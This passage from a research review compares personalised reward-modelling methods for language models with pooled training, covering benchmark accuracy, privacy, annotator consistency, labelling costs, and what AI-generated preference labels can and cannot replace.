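Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robotics tasks, not on language models, and each simulated user cared about a single goal. In a robot-arm task, the method predicted new choices with 94% accuracy, compared with 55% for a pooled reward model. In a humanoid task, its accuracy was only slightly higher than the pooled model's, at 78% compared with 76%.

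The rewards were less useful for training behaviour. In a kitchen task with four possible goals, robots trained on the anonymous version achieved the user's goal 5% of the time, and those trained on the pooled model never did. The success rate was 66% with a version that used the identity of the annotator who made each choice.

Language could pose a further problem, because the method picks up variation in the options as well as in people's tastes. If replies vary greatly in length, length may come out as one of the main directions even if nobody cares about it.

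### Accuracy against a pooled model

Cai and colleagues compared several of these methods with a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's pooled choices. They used data from 1,287 people in PRISM who had at least six conversations, and from 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the models on half of the people and treated the other half as new users, using some of each new user's comparisons to adapt the model and others to test it. In the Reddit results below, each person in the training half contributed 100 comparisons and each new user contributed 50. The figures are the share of each person's choices that the model predicted correctly, averaged across people.

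| | PRISM, people in training | PRISM, new users | Reddit, people in training | Reddit, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Hidden variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Low-rank (LoRe) | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

For new users, the best method correctly predicted about one more choice in every 140 than the pooled model on PRISM, and about one more in every 80 on Reddit. The hidden-variable model did no better than the pooled one, and LoRe did worse on PRISM. Cai and colleagues report slightly higher main results for their own method, 65.2% and 69.6% for new users, but those runs used representations from a newer reward model than most of the competing methods used. The table shows results with the older representations for all four methods.

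Pooled training raised scores far more than personalisation did. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM without any training on its data. Training on everyone's choices raised this by nearly five points, and the best personalised method added less than one more. Much of a general reward model's error on PRISM may therefore come from missing preferences that participants share.

That doesn't prove that people's preferences are nearly the same. A few noisy comparisons may be too few to reveal real differences. This would fit the somewhat larger gains on Reddit, where each person gave more feedback on a single kind of task. PRISM's answers also came from models of very different quality, so people could have made many of their choices by standards they share. Nobody knows how often these people would repeat their own choices, so it is unclear how far above 65% any model could score.

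Averages can hide people whom a model serves badly. Meta Reward Modeling predicted 38% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is below chance, though better than the other methods. Some of this is a selection effect, because each person has only a few test comparisons and some people fall into the worst tenth by bad luck.

### A benchmark with one question per user

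*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which personal preference is supposed to be the main difference between two responses. The test has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that addressed these points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes an item if it ranks the response that addresses the user's points higher.

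These are the results for methods that Ma and colleagues trained on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Hidden variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL (a mix of typical users) | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
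| SynthesizeMe (a written persona) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

The gains of up to ten points, much larger than those on PRISM, may not come from learning each user's preferences. With one question per person, the methods had no earlier comparisons by that person to learn from, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. They also generally withheld users' histories from the reward models. The differences could reflect how well each architecture judges responses in general.

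Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, without any information about the user. A model can therefore pick the "personal" response about three times in four by knowing what people tend to want. Gemini may have had an advantage in judging responses it had written. Human raters found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, with averages of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

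The benchmark shows that a user's history is hard to use. Adding past questions to a reward model's input made it less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of points the user would probably want covered. This recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded the accuracy without the history.

It is also uncertain whether a high score leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses they helped produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it guided reinforcement learning. These correlations are higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with six models they could easily be due to chance.

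### New users and changing preferences

For a user who has made no choices, the system relies on what it has learned about people in general. In personalised DPO this is the generic embedding, which developers can combine with a description that the user writes. After a few comparisons, a hidden-variable model can estimate the user's *z* and a low-rank model can fit the user's weights. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for new users rose steadily with the number of comparisons for all the methods they tested, though LoRe improved noticeably only once it had more comparisons.

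In their results, the models performed about as well for new users as for people in the training data. This could mean that the methods adapt quickly, or that the models barely used information about individuals. The methods' narrow lead over pooled training makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

All four designs treat a person's preferences as fixed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that most existing datasets record preferences at only one point in time, so researchers can't easily study change. A user may want brief replies for years and then, after a bereavement, want long, warm ones. If the model has 200 old comparisons from that user, a handful of new ones will hardly change the weights.

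Developers could give old comparisons less weight, for example by halving their weight every three months. This helps with lasting changes in a person's preferences, but it also discards some of the scarce data that made a personal model possible. It doesn't help with someone who wants short replies at work and warm ones at home, because their preferences depend on the situation and haven't changed.

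Personalisation can also hide changes in a person's preferences. Once a model gives someone only short replies, they can't choose a long one, even if they now prefer it. To detect such a change, developers would have to occasionally show a reply that the model predicts the user will dislike. Cai and colleagues raise the related worry that learning only from past choices could reinforce a person's biases and narrow what they see, and suggest constraints that keep some diversity.

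### The privacy cost of linked profiles

Learning an individual's preferences requires sensitive data. A record of someone's choices about grief, abortion or workplace disputes can reveal their religion, politics or health, even if they never state them. The profile learned from that record can reveal them too, because it is built to predict such choices.

Removing names isn't enough to protect people's privacy. Cai and colleagues warn that a model may memorise private information and reveal it in its responses even after developers delete explicit user IDs. A long list of choices linked to one person can also be distinctive enough to identify them, as could an unusual combination of demographic traits in the annotation data that Orlikowski and colleagues studied.

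Cai and colleagues recommend clear consent, anonymisation, storing as little personal information as possible, and limits on how long developers keep it. How fully developers can follow these recommendations depends partly on the model's design. In a low-rank model with two features, a company could fit a user's two weights, delete the comparisons used to fit them, and leave the weights on the user's device. Two weights reveal less about the user than an embedding with thousands of numbers. But without the comparisons, developers can't refit the weights when the shared features change, so the user would have to provide new ones.

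Deleting a user's profile also doesn't undo its influence on the shared part. If a user asks to be forgotten, the company can erase their weights or embedding at once, but the shared features still reflect their choices until the company retrains without that data.

Kalra and colleagues' method uses anonymous training data, so researchers don't have to keep linked records of annotators, although the user it serves still has to provide comparisons. Besides reducing accuracy, anonymity prevents researchers from reweighting the sample or removing the data of someone who withdraws consent, as it does with anonymous arena votes.

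## Cost, consistency and scale compared with a conventional pool

Personal profiles and representative samples also cost money that developers could spend on more comparisons from a small pool of contractors. Published cost figures are lower for the small pool, but they aren't directly comparable because they count different things.

### What one judgement costs

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 people, that comes to

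$$1{,}500 \times \tfrac{70}{60} \times £9 = £15{,}750$$

The total is approximate, since about 100 people did the survey but not the conversations. It leaves out platform fees, the cost of running 21 models, and staff time. The cost of a "judgement" also depends on what one counts:

| Unit | Number | Pay per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1,500 | £10.50 |
| Conversation | 8,011 | £1.97 |
| Set of responses judged | 27,172 | £0.58 |
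| Preference pair in Sana and colleagues' training data | 57,750 | £0.27 |
| Scored response | 68,371 | £0.23 |

Participants spent nearly four minutes per set on average, but that figure includes filling in the survey, writing prompts and giving written feedback. People who only had to choose between ready-made responses would have cost less.

Zhang and colleagues paid the annotators for Community Alignment much more, $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, it would have cost $0.93 to $3.00, and all 233,319 comparisons would have cost about $218,000 to $700,000. They also trained every annotator, included attention tests and had people audit the written explanations.

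At the cheap end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built a family of reward models with fewer than 20 trained annotators. Each human-labelled pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and, by the paper's estimate, cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That makes roughly 78,000 to 117,000 pairs, at a total cost of about $8,000 to $82,000.

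This is the closest of these projects to a conventional pool, but its low price is due to factors other than the pool's size. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. The pairs came from public datasets, so nobody had to write prompts. Language models had already checked many of the factual answers. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't tell which response was better. PRISM asked people for subjects on which such discarded pairs are common, so $0.10 to $0.70 is a poor guide to the cost of measuring contested preferences.

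Developers cannot use some of the judgements they pay for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. That raises the cost of each usable judgement by 18%. Weighting adds another 20% in the earlier example, where 1,000 weighted participants were equivalent to 836 unweighted ones. As a rough guide, the two together would raise PRISM's £0.58 to about £0.82.

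### Agreement with others and with oneself

Researchers usually measure consistency by how often two people agree, which was 73% to 77% for InstructGPT's labellers. When two people disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. Asking the same person the same question again helps to separate these explanations, because differences between people can't explain why one person's answer changes.

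For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of the other 32% may not be full reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Choices first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

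Suppose that people repeat their own choice 75% of the time and that two people agree 65% of the time. In a simple model of random slips, everyone has one true preference in each comparison and reports the opposite with probability *e*, independently each time. A person's two answers match if they slip neither time or both times:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.146$$

Two people who truly agree also give matching answers 75% of the time. Two people who truly differ match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 25% of the time. If *d* is the share of comparisons on which two people truly differ, then

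$$0.75(1-d) + 0.25\,d = 0.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.20$$

The two people give different answers 35% of the time but truly differ only 20% of the time. More generally, with a repeat rate *R* and an agreement rate *A*, the model gives $d = (R-A)/(2R-1)$. The result is sensitive to *R*:

| People repeat their own choice | Implied true difference if two people agree 65% of the time |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0% |
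| 70% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 35% |

A researcher who never asks the same person a question twice can't tell whether 65% agreement between annotators reflects careless answers or real differences in what they want.

In the same model, slips limit what personalisation can achieve. Even a reward model that captured everyone's true preferences would predict only 85% of their choices. If opinion were split in the same proportions on every comparison, the best pooled model would predict 77%, so personalisation could add about 8 points. With a repeat rate of 68%, it could add less than 3. This may partly explain why the gains on PRISM and Reddit are only about one point.

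Real slips are less uniform than this, since people waver more when two responses are nearly equal. A different account also fits both figures. People might have no preference in half of the comparisons and choose at random, but never slip in the other half. They would again repeat 75% of their choices. Agreement of 65% would then mean that two people have different preferences on only 10% of all comparisons.

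Agreement also depends on which answers people can choose. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and chose opposite sides in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other didn't. The kind of judgement may matter as well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, since random ratings would pass it 52% of the time, but judging similarity seems more consistent than judging which response is better.

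### How guidelines raise agreement

Detailed guidelines can make people agree much more often, as in the hate speech experiment. The Skywork team tested whether such guidelines also improve a reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set of labels. The average benchmark score was 71.0 before this step.

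| What annotators had | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The protocol required annotators to look up facts and have code run, which helps explain why their labels improved. But language models drafted the guidelines for individual pairs, and annotators who follow the same guideline will agree even if their own preferences differ. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, which clearer instructions can reduce, from real differences, which they think annotation shouldn't remove. If a guideline for the grieving user's prompt favours practical advice, a religious annotator and a secular one may both choose the practical reply, although neither would want it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may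 miss minority preferences.

### Answers without a settled preference

Some annotators may not have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that many people gave close to random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions at different times. Such answers are called non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task.

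The researchers found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant said "Hello", got the same greeting back three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

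The 57% is a share of cases already chosen for their inconsistency, not of all PRISM ratings. The figure is also partly circular, because the researchers used the content to tell the categories apart and counted inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes. PRISM participants also rated up to four responses side by side, so the same greeting might deserve different scores depending on the responses shown with it.

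A wider search included prompts that were only similar. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% of 673 pairs did. But the researchers chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of these differences within a person. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third will exceed one standard deviation however consistent people are.

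The detailed PluriHarms results are stronger evidence. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. More consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Excluding the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

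This shows that filtering annotators for consistency can change the outcome, but not that it improves it. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators during recruitment.

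Repeating every question would double the bill, which developers may find too expensive, but about 800 repeats would be enough to measure a repeat rate of 75% to within 3 points. At PRISM's price that is £464, or 3% of what the participants earned, though developers would also have to bring people back. Repeats won't show when people interpret a question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be perfectly consistent, while answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean comforting.

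These checks matter most for individualised feedback, because a personal model may have only a few choices to learn from, while a pooled model averages slips over many people. At the 14.6% slip rate above, asking someone three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error to about 6%, at three times the cost.

### Twelve million extra pairs

More data averages out random errors but not errors shared across the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by language models. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set produced a reward model no better than one trained on the starting set alone. Combining the popular public datasets gave an average score of 68.9, below the 69.4 from the best single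 dataset.

The team spread a small amount of human work over a large dataset. Annotators carefully labelled a small set of pairs. The team used these to find the reward model's mistakes, then searched the unchecked data for pairs like the ones it got wrong. Language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

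By the eighth round, the version with human guidance scored 83, while a version without it levelled off at 74 to 75. In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.

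Many of these benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer, and about three quarters of the pairs in the collection were objective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that careful labels matter more than volume when answers can be checked. The results for individual public datasets suggest that this does not extend to preferences. A reward model trained on about 100,000 unchecked votes from Chatbot Arena visitors averaged only 61.7, well below most of the others, but it was the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4% accuracy.

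To help others plan, Liu, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the total labelling budget *B*:

$$B \approx c_H N_H + c_G N_G + c_A N_A$$

Here *N* is the number of labels and *c* the cost of each, for human labels (*H*), AI labels guided by human examples (*G*) and mostly automatic filtering (*A*). They assume costs of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 per label, respectively. With $50,000, a developer could buy 100,000 human labels. Their alternative is 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided ones and several million automatic ones, but the human and guided labels alone would use the whole budget. The same money would cover 50,000 human, 250,000 guided and 1.25 million automatic labels.

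### What AI labels can replace

Guided AI labels cost a tenth as much, which gives developers a reason to use fewer people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI and human labels in 14 replicated studies, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies where people agreed more, agreement between people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with people. In the other seven, agreement between people was 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44 agreement with people. By this measure, a recent model's labels match a person's about as well as another person's do.

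A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without reproducing the ways in which they differ. If 70% of people prefer response A, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time, but never represents the other 30%. Using several AI judges may not capture these differences either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons, compared with 44% for two people. A developer who saw only the AI verdicts could easily mistake them for a consensus among people.

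AI labels are most useful for answers that people can check. The Skywork team found that language models were faster and more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, where few annotators were experts. Without human guidance, the models matched the human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and similar examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. Those labels came from the team's own protocol, so agreement with them is not evidence that the models captured what different people want.

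AI labellers can also apply a rule that people have already agreed on, as in Constitutional AI, but their labels can't replace evidence about a particular person. When GPT-4o played the role of PRISM participants for Li and colleagues, personalised models won 62–66% of comparisons, but when participants themselves judged such models in *PRISM-X*, the gains over pooled tuning were only marginal.

### How the bill grows

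A representative sample becomes expensive when developers want to know what each group thinks about each topic. Estimating one group's preference on one topic to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 people. Covering 22 topics and ten groups therefore takes 22,000 judgements, which would cost about £12,800 at PRISM's price. Doing this in five languages would cost about £64,000, excluding translation. A conventional pool could cover the 22 topics in one language for about £1,300, because it treats everyone as a single group.

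Once the public has written a set of rules, the cost of applying them grows slowly. At the $0.05 that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume for a guided AI label, a million labels would cost $50,000, compared with $500,000 for human ones. The consultation and staff time come on top, but their cost doesn't rise with the number of labels. Developers do need people to check how the judging model applies the rules, particularly in languages it handles less well. (Over 95% of Skywork's pairs were in English.)

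The cost of individualised feedback depends mainly on the number of users. Paying a million users what PRISM's participants earned would cost £10.5 million. A company would instead have to learn from the choices people make while using its product. These choices are free, but chatbots usually show only one response at a time, so comparisons between responses are scarce.

New models also add to the cost. Skywork's reuse of public datasets shows that old comparisons can still help to train a reward model, but those comparisons can't show whether people like responses that only a newer model would write. Repeating PRISM for four releases a year would cost £63,000 in participants' pay alone. Rules can be applied to a new model without another vote, though their effects may change. Personal profiles can be reused only if the features behind them stay the same.

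### Choosing between the approaches

A representative sample of the public helps little when a developer wants a model to get tax deadlines right, because the correct date doesn't depend on what people prefer. It matters more when deciding how the model should talk about religion, since the people in a small pool may agree with each other and still disagree with most users.

| Feedback | What it costs | What it measures | When it suits the task |
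|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pool | Least per judgement, e.g. $0.10–0.70 a pair at Skywork, with AI help | How well responses meet the developer's standard | Checkable facts, code, following instructions |
| Representative sample | £0.58 a set in PRISM before overheads, multiplied by the groups and languages studied | What a defined population prefers, and where its groups differ | One default that has to serve many people, including on contested values |
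| Public rules | A consultation and staff time, then a few cents per AI label | What people endorse in principle | Standards that should be open to public argument, such as political impartiality |
| Individualised feedback | Repeated judgements from every user, plus privacy safeguards | What one person chooses, as far as the choices are stable | Tone, length and contested values, where users can have different answers |
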